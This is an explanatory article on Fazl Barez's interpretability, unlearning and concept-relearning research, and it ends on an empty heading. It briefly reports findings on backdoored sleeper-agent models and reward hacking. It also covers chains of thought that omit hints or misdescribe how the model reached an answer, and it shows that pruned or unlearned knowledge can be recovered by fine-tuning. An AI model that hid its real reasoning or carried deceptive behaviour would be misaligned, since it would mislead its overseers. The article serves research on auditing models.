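# Fazl Barez's research on interpretability, unlearning and concept relearning

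## Fazl Barez's career and the ideas his research uses

Fazl Barez is an artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab. Much of his work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Throughout this work, he studies whether people can tell what such a model has learned by examining its internal parts, and whether they can permanently remove some of it, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

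Both questions arise from the way developers make these models. A language model gains its knowledge through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and no labels show what each number does. Developers can test the outputs, but in *Fazl Barez*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Barez argues that a model that does well on a set of tests will not necessarily behave safely in a new situation. He wants to know whether understanding a model's internal mechanisms can help people evaluate and control behaviour that tests alone would miss. He considers a plausible explanation only a first step, because researchers also need evidence that the mechanism they describe causes the behaviour.

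Interpretability can help with unlearning. One way to remove a piece of knowledge from a model is to find the parts that store it and disable them, which requires some ability to interpret the model's internals. Examining the internals again afterwards is one way to check whether traces of the knowledge remain.

### From Edinburgh to Oxford

Barez earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, according to *Fazl Barez*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Barez also interned at Huawei from July 2020 to February 2021, working on recommender systems, and at Amazon from September 2021 to April 2022, working on interpretability, according to the Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*, a biography from the doctoral years. Some of the early papers on Barez's publication list deal with reinforcement learning, in which a program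 learns by trial and error. One of them, *System III*, used knowledge about a task to steer the learning program away from unsafe actions. From 2023, most of the listed papers are about language models.

While still a doctoral researcher, Barez was co-director of Apart Research, an organisation that helps newcomers start in AI safety research. He was also its head of research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Dr Fazl Barez* also lists past posts as a technology and security policy fellow at the RAND Corporation and a research consultant at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to Barez's homepage, he worked with Anthropic's alignment team in 2024 and 2025 on deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its designers did not intend. Barez co-authored *Sleeper Agents* (2024), led by Evan Hubinger, which reported that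 deliberately planted deceptive behaviour can survive safety training.

Older biographies still list Apart as a current post, but the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* is a better guide to his present roles. Barez is a Senior Researcher at Oxford and leads the lab within Information Engineering. He is also an Honorary Fellow at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, a Visiting Fellow at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and a Visiting Scholar at CHAI, an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and has research affiliations in Cambridge and Singapore. The lab's second principal investigator, Robert Trager, works on the design of AI governance at institutional, national and international levels. The lab is still growing, and in September 2026 Oxford advertised for a *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* to study systems that keep learning after release.

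Barez's funding comes partly from the AI industry, which his research studies. He names OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA among his funders, along with Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. He also advises the AI company Martian and leads its one-million-dollar interpretability prize, according to Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Fazl Barez*. Readers may want to know about these ties when reading papers on whether companies' safeguards work, though the ties do not discredit the results.

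### Mentoring, teaching and workshops

Much of the research began with people who were new to the field. Apart runs weekend hackathons called "research sprints", in which anyone can try a small project. It hosted 17 of them in 2023, according to its funding page on Manifund. Promising teams can then join Apart Lab, an online fellowship of three to six months that provides mentoring and project management. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Apart's current co-director, describes publication as the final step in his profile of himself.

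*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), the central study in Barez's work on removal, followed it and was published in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Lo, Cohen and Barez thank Esben Kran of Apart for organising the hackathon and acknowledge support from Apart Lab. Michelle Lo is the first author, which in machine learning is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, and the paper lists her and Barez as equal contributors. The two later sought funding for another project, *evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*.

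*Results from the interpretability hackathon* includes a project in which Hoelscher-Obermaier and two others examined whether a technique for changing single facts in a model, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, has unintended side effects. Hoelscher-Obermaier was later first author, with Barez as last author, of *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, which reported large side effects that existing tests did not detect. The shared subject suggests that the paper grew out of the hackathon project.

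Other former mentees on Barez's homepage were first authors too. Alex Foote led *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a tool that automatically draws a readable diagram of the text patterns one part of a model responds to. Barez reports that OpenAI adopted the method to evaluate its own interpretability tools. Luke Marks led the work on feedback training and then went to MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Lovis Heindrich and Clement Neo are first authors of more recent papers on TSG Lab's publications page.

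Barez teaches a course on AI safety and alignment at Oxford and another on interpretability. The first ran over five days in October 2025. Its programme, University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), began with the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend), then covered training methods, interpretability and finally governance. The lectures were open to all Oxford students, and a smaller group of doctoral students did practical work in the afternoons. This included an exercise in activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Guest lecturers included Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda.

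The lab also holds seminars with outside speakers. TSG Lab's *Dr Fazl Barez* lists a talk by Peter Hase of Stanford on faithful reasoning and controllable knowledge on 20 March 2026, and one a week later by Alexander Pan of Meta on teaching language models to translate internal values into ordinary language. In June, Hadas Orgad of Harvard spoke about the mechanism behind models' harmful responses.

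Barez helped organise the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the procedures a network has learned into steps that people can follow. The workshop accepted 93 papers. In their call for papers, the organisers raised the concern that editing and pruning a model often have unintended side effects, which is close to Barez's own research, and cited the papers led by Lo and Hoelscher-Obermaier. Barez was again an organiser of NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), attended by more than 600 people in San Diego on 7 December 2025. The listing for a third edition, ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, names Andrew Lee and Iván Arcuschin Moreno as organisers instead.

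On 19 July 2025, Barez took part in two ICML workshops in Vancouver, as one of eight organisers of the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* and as a panellist at the Actionable Interpretability workshop. The second workshop was about how insight into a model can lead to practical improvements. Barez took up the same problem in the abstract of a February 2026 talk for Metrics and Models, where he writes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that would let experts in fields such as medicine question a model and order corrections without knowing how it works inside.

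### Reading a model

Lo and colleagues worked with small language models trained for a task like marking the place names in a sentence. Given "Maria flew from Lima to Oslo", a model doing this task should mark "Lima" and "Oslo" and no other words.

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones. Neurons do this computing. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, combines the results and outputs a single number, called its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every word. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on "Lima" and close to 0 on "flew". DistilBERT, a small model used in the relearning study, has 66 million parameters,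 which are the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts.

Interpretability is the study of what these internal parts represent and compute. The most direct method is to collect the words that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. If the words are "Lima", "Oslo", "Kenya" and "Texas", the researcher has probably found a concept neuron, one that activates strongly on words tied to a single concept. A neuron's layer can also indicate what it represents. Lo and colleagues cite Durrani and colleagues (2020), who found neurons for word forms mainly in the lower and middle layers and neurons for more advanced features, such as syntax, in the higher ones.

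Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different concepts. For example, a neuron might activate on both place names and the names of months. A high activation then doesn't indicate which concept is present, and removing the neuron to get rid of place names may also damage the handling of months.

A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents. Suppose that a month activates only the first of two neurons, a surname only the second, and a place name both. The pattern across the two neurons then identifies each of the three features. However, a month and a surname together would produce the same pattern as a place name, so superposition works best when features seldom occur together. How far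 real models rely on superposition was still an open question in the 2024 workshop's call for papers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixture. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features from a much longer list. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from these features while keeping only a few of them active on any one word. When both neurons in the example are active, "place name" alone is a sparser description than "month plus surname", so training should favor that description. The resulting features are often easier to interpret than neurons. However, someone still has to look at the words that activate each feature and name it, and the model may not rely on a feature that looks sensible.

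A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance, for instance whether the current word is a place name. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the network stops marking "Lima" as a place name. Barez asks for this kind of causal evidence.

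### Changing a model

Developers usually build a model for one task by taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on a narrower dataset, which is called fine-tuning. In the running example, that dataset would be sentences in which people have labelled the place names. Fine-tuning changes the existing weights, so it can build on whatever the model already represents about places.

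Marking place names has right and wrong answers, but a chatbot that advises travellers often has no single correct reply to give, so developers turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a second model standing in for them, rate the chatbot's replies, and training moves it towards outputs that earn high ratings. This may produce helpful advice or advice that merely sounds agreeable, and the ratings alone will not always separate the two. Marks, Barez and colleagues therefore looked inside models for learned feedback patterns, their term for the changes in activations, caused by feedback training, that make the outputs score better.

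Pruning, a blunter way to change a model, removes neurons by setting their weights to zero. Engineers normally prune to save computing power, so they remove the neurons that contribute least. Lo and colleagues instead pruned the neurons most strongly tied to place names, to see whether the model would relearn the concept.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. This can be attempted by pruning or by further training that discourages the unwanted outputs. After successful unlearning, the model in the example would no longer mark "Lima" but could still recognise "Maria" as a person's name. For AI safety, the target would be hazardous knowledge, and in 2025 Barez led a paper on the open problems in removing it.

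A model that fails to mark "Lima" right after the edit may later regain the concept. Relearning happens when further training brings back removed knowledge. Lo and colleagues call a pruned model's recovery of a lost concept in its remaining neurons "neuroplasticity", a term from brain science. The further training doesn't have to target the lost concept, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can fine-tune it.

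## 2023 to 2026: Reading learned feedback inside a model, and the limits of interpretability

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Luke Marks, Amir Abdullah, Barez and colleagues tried to measure how closely a model's learned feedback patterns match the feedback it was trained on. Marks, Abdullah and Barez contributed equally.

### Looking for the reward inside the model

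To check a reading of the model, the researchers needed a reward they knew exactly, so they used a word list in place of live raters. The list, called VADER, gives each word a score from -4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), averaged over ten people's ratings. Three small models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, learned to continue film reviews, and each text earned this reward:

reward = (sum of the words' scores) ÷ 5, kept between -10 and +10

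"I loved this great film" contains "loved" (2.9) and "great" (3.1), so it earns 6.0 ÷ 5 = 1.2. Word order makes no difference.

Marks and colleagues then picked the five layers whose weights had changed most, looking only at the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that contains the neurons. These were mostly the deeper layers, though Pythia-70m has only six layers, so all but one were picked.

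They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each chosen layer. Given a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes a list of features f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Wᵀf. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

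The squared distance penalises poor rebuilding, and the sum penalises the use of many features at once. The weight α, 0.001 in most runs, sets the balance between them. In the earlier example, two neurons both have an activation of 1 on a place name. If every feature has length one, "place name" alone rebuilds the pair with a feature value of about 1.41, while "month plus surname" needs two values of 1, which sum to 2. Both rebuild the pair perfectly, so "place name" has the lower penalty overall.

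The researchers next wrote triples of positive, neutral and negative text, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The activation delta for "great" is the distance between the rebuilt activations on "great" and on "okay". The delta for "awful" is the distance between "awful" and "okay", made negative. The researchers then rescaled the deltas to the range of the reward and trained a linear probe to predict them from the activations. If a model had learned the word list, the probe's predictions should follow the list's scores.

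They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, for two more tasks. One task rewarded helpful and harmless replies, and the other rewarded toxic ones. They added a larger model, Gemma-2b, to the three small ones, and the probes only had to classify a text as positive or negative.

### What the probes measured

On the film reviews, the predictions correlated only weakly with the word list. The table below gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

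| Model | Kendall's tau (p-value) | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign | Average reward before and after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 (0.26) | 81.4% | 92.2% | 2.07, 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 (0.014) | 82.4% | 90.6% | 1.95, 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 (0.48) | 76.4% | 84.2% | 1.43, 1.43 |
| Untrained probe | -0.037 (0.55) | | | |

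Only the result for Pythia-160m is statistically significant. Marks and colleagues call it a high correlation, but a tau of 0.093 means the probe put roughly 55 of every 100 pairs of words in the right order, compared with about 50 by guessing. Some errors were large. For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe gave "precious" a score of -0.81, when the true score was 2.7.

The researchers blame the low correlations partly on the difficulty of predicting exact scores, and point out that the probes usually got the sign right. That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe with the right sign for 81% of positive words and 92% of negative ones will rank most positive words above most negative ones, which alone would give a tau above 0.3 in an even mix of the two. A test set with far more words of one kind than the other might account for the difference. When the researchers repeated the test on negative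 words only, they described the correlations in two models as significant, although the p-values were about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The probes for the other two tasks classified at least 99.8% of texts correctly in every model, but this may be weak evidence about feedback training. Marks and colleagues had produced the positive and negative texts by rewriting the same entries, and the probe's labels came from the resulting triples and from distances between the activations that the probe received. A probe could reach this score just by detecting a difference between the activations for polite and toxic texts, which probably existed before the feedback training too.

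Training the same probe on the version of each model from before feedback training would have tested this, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include that control. The closest is a side experiment with a different reward, in which GPT-4 described 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-70m before feedback training and 50 after it. Opinions or reviews of films appeared in 13 of the descriptions from before training and 21 of those from after. The researchers distrust the 13 because all the sample texts were film reviews, which may have skewed GPT-4's descriptions. The missing control matters for the paper's main claim because the paper defines a learned feedback pattern as a change caused by training, and a probe on the trained model alone cannot show what changed.

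Removing features gives more direct evidence. GPT-4 picked out the features that seemed related to the film-review task, and Marks and colleagues set them to zero. The average reward over 1,000 completions fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, fell slightly in Pythia-70m and did not change in GPT-Neo-125m. So some of these features probably help produce positive text in at least one model. The result would have been more convincing if they had compared it with removing other features, because almost any damage might lower the reward a little.

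Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder can learn features that the model doesn't use, or merge several of the model's features into one. They also say that their method may show which features accompany positive feedback, but doesn't explain how those features interact to produce an output.

### Whether autoencoder features carry over to new material

Barez returned to the doubt about autoencoder features in a paper he co-supervised, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track whether a question can be answered from the information given. For example, n × t cannot be calculated from n = 17 and u = 38, and a passage about the merging of German schools may not contain the date a question asks for. A feature that represents answerability in general should respond in both cases.

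The researchers used ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 features. They searched for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages and questions. For comparison, they trained linear probes directly on the model's activations. On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. The gap isn't surprising, since the probes had many more parameters to fit to the task.

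Results on other kinds of question were erratic. In the deeper of the two layers studied, several features and the linear probe did well on equations. The top features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions, while the linear probe did badly on questions where the model had to tell real actors from invented names. Combining several features improved accuracy over the best single feature only on SQuAD. Even small differences in the training examples changed how well the linear probes transferred.

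However, the autoencoders contained useful features for the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features with over 80% accuracy in every one. The search on SQuAD had missed them. This is still a serious problem in practice, because someone auditing a model for a danger that has not yet appeared has no examples of it to search with.

The study covers one family of models and fairly simple search methods, so it doesn't rule out better methods. But it gives another reason for caution about the near-perfect feedback probes. Marks and colleagues tested those probes on texts made in the same way as the training texts, and Heindrich and colleagues found that high accuracy in such tests poorly predicts accuracy under other conditions.

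### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is far easier than training autoencoders, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the steps should not be treated as a record of how the model reached its answer unless other evidence supports them. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems.

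They call a chain faithful if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the chain includes everything relevant that influenced the answer. Most of their evidence comes from other groups' experiments in which a chain failed at least one of these conditions.

In several of these experiments, researchers added something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. One group reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the chains never mentioned the pattern. Another group inserted a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

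Other chains of thought contain errors that should have made the final answer wrong. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so the 13 must have come from some computation not written in the chain. Researchers at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its internal computation. The model combined something like a lookup table with a rough estimate of the sum, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

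Barez and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is that many components of these models work in parallel, sometimes on different routes to the same answer, while a chain of thought can present only one sequence of steps. They give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. They acknowledge that much of the support for this explanation comes from smaller models. The hint experiments also used models that developers have since replaced. One comparison they cite suggests some improvement. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

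Zaman and Srivastava's reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), objects to the hint tests, which count a chain as unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint that affected the answer. They argue that this confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since any short text about a large parallel computation has to leave something out. On questions that need several reasoning steps, many of the chains flagged by the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the hints much more often when given more computation for each answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

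This is a good objection to using the hint test alone, and the 25% and 39% figures don't measure the share of all reasoning that is honest. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain can still be informative and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication. But what a chain leaves out matters a great deal for safety. If a medical model recommends a drug because the prompt hinted at it, and its chain lists the symptoms accurately but omits the hint, a doctor reading the chain misses the most important fact. The reply also doesn't cover the silent corrections or the addition example, which do not depend on hints.

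Barez and colleagues propose testing whether the steps in a chain of thought affect the answer. The simplest way is to delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, although odd wording may itself change the answer. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead replace the activations tied to a step. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, used this second method after penalising models for unfaithful reasoning. The models produced long, strategic-looking chains, but their answers often did not depend on the chains' content.

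Another approach is to change the model so that it has to use its written reasoning. The University of Oxford lists *Causal Chain of Thought: Mitigating Attention Leakage via Context Isolation* among Barez's recent publications, and the title suggests work of this kind. A separate paper, *CASE* (2026), describes one such method. Normally, a model writing its answer can draw directly on the user's instruction through attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. CASE blocks that path, so the instruction can influence the answer only through the reasoning. It also trains the model to give the same answer when the instruction changes but the reasoning stays fixed. Some information could still leak, because the model has already read the instruction while writing the reasoning, and its activations at the reasoning's words may carry information that the words themselves do not.

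Even a complete block would guarantee only that the steps affect the answer. Barez and colleagues note that a chain can do this and still omit other causes of the answer.

### Letting experts question and correct a model

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) details the system for non-specialists that he described in his February talk. His main example is a family doctor whose AI model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency. When the doctor asks why, the system examines the model's internals and reports that the model relied on how common the condition is in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, and says so.

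A second AI system, the interpretability agent, would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internal parts and locate the features or circuits responsible. It would compare several editing methods, predict their side effects, change the model permanently, and check the result on similar cases. The model should stop making this mistake but still consider iron deficiency where it is plausible.

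Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps the expert catch errors and decide faster. This is a more demanding standard than the one in the learned-feedback study, where GPT-4 helped validate the probes and no user had to act on the result. He also contrasts his plan with recent tools, such as Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders, that translate a model's activations into ordinary language but do not change the model. He considers these tools useful components, to which his system would add the expert's feedback and the edit to the model.

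So far this is a plan with eight research questions, and Barez says it is "not a finished system". Several steps depend on methods whose weaknesses his papers document. The agent would have to find the right features, but Heindrich and colleagues showed that a standard search can miss them. It would also have to edit the model without side effects, but the earlier paper led by Hoelscher-Obermaier found large side effects from editing single facts.

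Because the edits are permanent, an expert's mistake could persist in the model. One of Barez's own examples illustrates this risk, apparently by accident. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this diagnosis as too pessimistic and jet lag as more likely. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and a doctor would want to rule out a blood clot in the lung, a known danger after long flights. Steering the model towards jet lag in similar cases would make it less safe for every later patient. Checking for side effects might not catch this, because the edit would have done exactly what the expert asked. A working system would probably need several experts to review a correction before it became permanent.

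## 2024: Language models relearn concepts after pruning

Lo and colleagues tested how long one very direct correction to a language model, pruning a concept's neurons, survives further training. The models regained the concept within a few passes over the training data. The paper also describes where the concept went and which neurons took it over, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the recovery itself.

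### Finding and deleting the neurons

The experiment used DistilBERT and two models that read text only from left to right, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. Lo and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on CoNLL-2003, a set of news sentences in which people had labelled names as persons, places, organisations or miscellaneous. The English training set has about 15,000 sentences and 7,140 place names. They trained each model for three epochs, or passes over the data.

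The paper describes GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but its results list only 12 layers above the input layer, which fits the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. All three models were far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

To rank the neurons, the researchers used another dataset, in which words carry concept labels. They calculated each neuron's average activation, q, over the words with each label. The neuron's score for a label z is:

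r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over every other label z′

They used only two labels, place names and everything else, so the score is the gap between two averages. A toy example with three neurons shows how this works:

| Neuron | Average on place names | Average on other words | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3 |

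Neuron A is a concept neuron in the ordinary sense. Neuron B activates less on place names than on other words, but it ranks above C because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. The ranking therefore finds neurons that distinguish place names from other words, including some that may have low activations on place names.

The researchers then pruned the top half of the ranking and trained the model on the same task for another eight epochs. The whole cycle, from the first fine-tuning to the last epoch, took about an hour on one graphics processor.

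### How well the models recovered

The results use a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the names a model marks that are right) with recall (the share of the true names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

After pruning, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, so its F1 was 0.034. The January 2024 preprint reports these averages over three runs, for all four kinds of name together:

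| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance after pruning, then recovered nearly all of it. In a single run on place names alone, its score fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then rose to 0.955.

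But the pruning left DistilBERT almost unable to recognise names of any kind, not just place names. Place names make up about 30% of the names in the English test data, so a model that had lost only those would still have an overall F1 of roughly 0.77. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the neurons for person names, the overall score fell to 0.037, almost the same as in the place-name experiment. So DistilBERT recovered from heavy general damage, which may be quite different from recovering one cleanly removed concept.

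The comparison with random pruning also raises doubts about the ranking. Removing a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons lowered its score much more than removing the half most strongly tied to place names. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't hold concepts that the task needs, but if so, random pruning should have done less harm. Random pruning may have done more harm because it removed about half of the input layer's neurons, damaging the information that every later layer receives. Concept pruning left that layer nearly whole, since the ranking put almost none of its neurons in the top half. The paper reports no random pruning of DistilBERT, the model in which concept pruning did the most harm.

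DistilGPT2 ended with a higher score than it started with, and the researchers suggest that neuroplasticity might improve performance. A simpler explanation is that the model had eight more epochs of training after the original three. They could have checked this by training an unpruned copy for eight more epochs.

A more serious problem is that the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names. A network that had completely lost the concept could have relearned it from those labels, just as the original model learned it in three epochs. DistilBERT's return to 0.915 in two epochs isn't obviously faster than that. The experiment therefore can't distinguish knowledge that survived pruning from knowledge the model learned afresh.

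*From Dormant to Deleted*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, includes the missing comparison with a network that never had the knowledge. Unlearning had reduced accuracy on the removed examples to about 50%, and further training on only the other examples raised it to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the removed examples stayed at 50%, so the unlearned models must have kept some information about them. For language models, Deeb and Roger retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others that can't be guessed from them.

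The result is still a useful warning for a company releasing a pruned model, even without this control. Anyone with the weights and labelled examples of the removed concept could probably restore it with little retraining, whether or not any of the original knowledge survived.

### Where the concept went

To trace the concept through the layers, Lo and colleagues divided the ranking into groups of 100 neurons and gave every neuron in a group the same saliency score, from 1.0 for the top group down towards 0 for the bottom. They counted neurons with scores above 0.5 as salient, which is roughly the top half of the ranking.

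DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, held 22.1% of the salient neurons before pruning and 9.0% after retraining. Layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. The researchers conclude that the concept moved from later layers to earlier ones.

But saliency only compares neurons with each other. Half of them would rank as salient even in a model that knew nothing about places, so the scores can't show that the concept came back. Pruning also changes each layer's share of the salient neurons, because it removes more neurons from some layers than others. The paper's neuron numbers imply that each layer of DistilBERT has 768 units. If the pruned half was distributed like the salient neurons, layer 6 lost nearly 600 of its units and kept only 6% or 7% of all the remaining neurons. Its 9.0% share of the salient neurons would then be larger than its size predicts. Layer 4 would have kept about 15% of the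 remaining neurons, so its rise to 20.1% may partly reflect a real change.

The two columns in the preprint's table for DistilGPT2 are almost certainly in the wrong order. As labelled, they show the same movement, with layer 6's share falling from 25.8% to 7.8%. But a model that has lost half its neurons should have about half as many in the top half of its ranking as it had before. The totals calculated from the percentages are 1,300 for the column labelled as the unpruned model and 2,700 for the column labelled as the pruned one. The table for random pruning, which starts from the same model, has 2,700 before and 1,300 after. It also puts layer 6's share before pruning at 7.0%, close to the 7.8% that the first table lists after retraining.

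With the columns swapped, layer 6's share in DistilGPT2 rose from 7.8% to 25.8%. The last layer's share in GPT-2 also rose, from 0.8% to 11.2%, the largest of any layer. So only DistilBERT fits the claim that the concept moved to earlier layers. In the other two models, pruning had removed relatively few neurons from the last layer, so many remained there that could rank highly.

The researchers measured saliency before pruning and after two, four, six and eight epochs of retraining. Measuring it immediately after pruning would have shown how much of the change came from the pruning alone.

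They also tried to remove the broader concept of North America by pruning the neurons most strongly tied to origins in the United States, Mexico and Canada. The concept returned, but they describe the recovery as not significant. Most layers ended with an average saliency between 0.45 and 0.65, close to the middle of the scale.

### Whether the new neurons were ready for the concept

Lo and colleagues suggest that the neurons that took over the concept were "primed" because they already represented something similar. To test this, they took the five words that best accounted for a neuron's activations before pruning and the five that did so after retraining. They used Word2Vec, which assigns similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, and averaged the lists within each set of five. If the two averages are w and w′, then:

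similarity = (w · w′) ÷ (‖w‖ × ‖w′‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. A value near 1 means the neuron responds to similar words before and after. The researchers treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

For place names in DistilBERT, many neurons scored above 0.5 on both saliency and similarity. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity regardless of their saliency, which only weakly supports the idea of priming. If neurons that did not regain the concept also resemble their earlier state, high similarity may only mean that retraining changed most neurons little. Average similarity in DistilGPT2's layers also stayed above 0.5 after random pruning.

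For person names, the layer most responsive to the concept had changed the most after eight epochs, which is the opposite of what priming predicts. Layer 6 had the highest average saliency, 0.872, but its average similarity was only 0.043, compared with 0.925 in the input layer, 0.557 in layer 1, 0.209 in layer 4 and 0.107 in layer 5. According to the paper, however, most neurons learned concepts very similar to their old ones.

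Some individual neurons fit the idea no better. One of the most salient neurons after two epochs had previously responded to "M20", "Laws", "Nafta", "Flight" and "WTO", but then responded to "Ghana", "Normandy", "Thousand", "Troy" and "Holiday". Another switched from responding to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson" to responding to words such as "Congo" and "Delhi". This second neuron might count as primed, since surnames and place names are both names.

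Lo and colleagues are more careful when discussing their work's limitations, saying only that concepts tend to move to neurons that held similar ones and that the exact relationship between saliency and similarity is unclear.

They further argue that retraining makes neurons polysemantic by mixing the returning concept with old ones. Their main example is neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT:

| Stage | Words with the highest activations |
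|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| 2 epochs of retraining | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

The neuron clearly changed, but it seems to have become less mixed. Its top words had little in common before pruning. Four of the last five describe a nationality or region, and none of the five is a place name. CoNLL-2003 puts words like "Maltese" in the miscellaneous group, so the neuron may have learned a different category from the one the researchers pruned.

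A neuron from the person-name experiment is a better example of mixing. It kept "exist" among its top words and added "Hoover" and "Spencer". A few examples can't show how common such mixing is, and the paper has no count of polysemantic neurons before and after retraining. The published abstract is slightly more cautious than the preprint's, with "suggest" replacing "demonstrate" in the claim that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons.

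### Later work on recovery and single neurons

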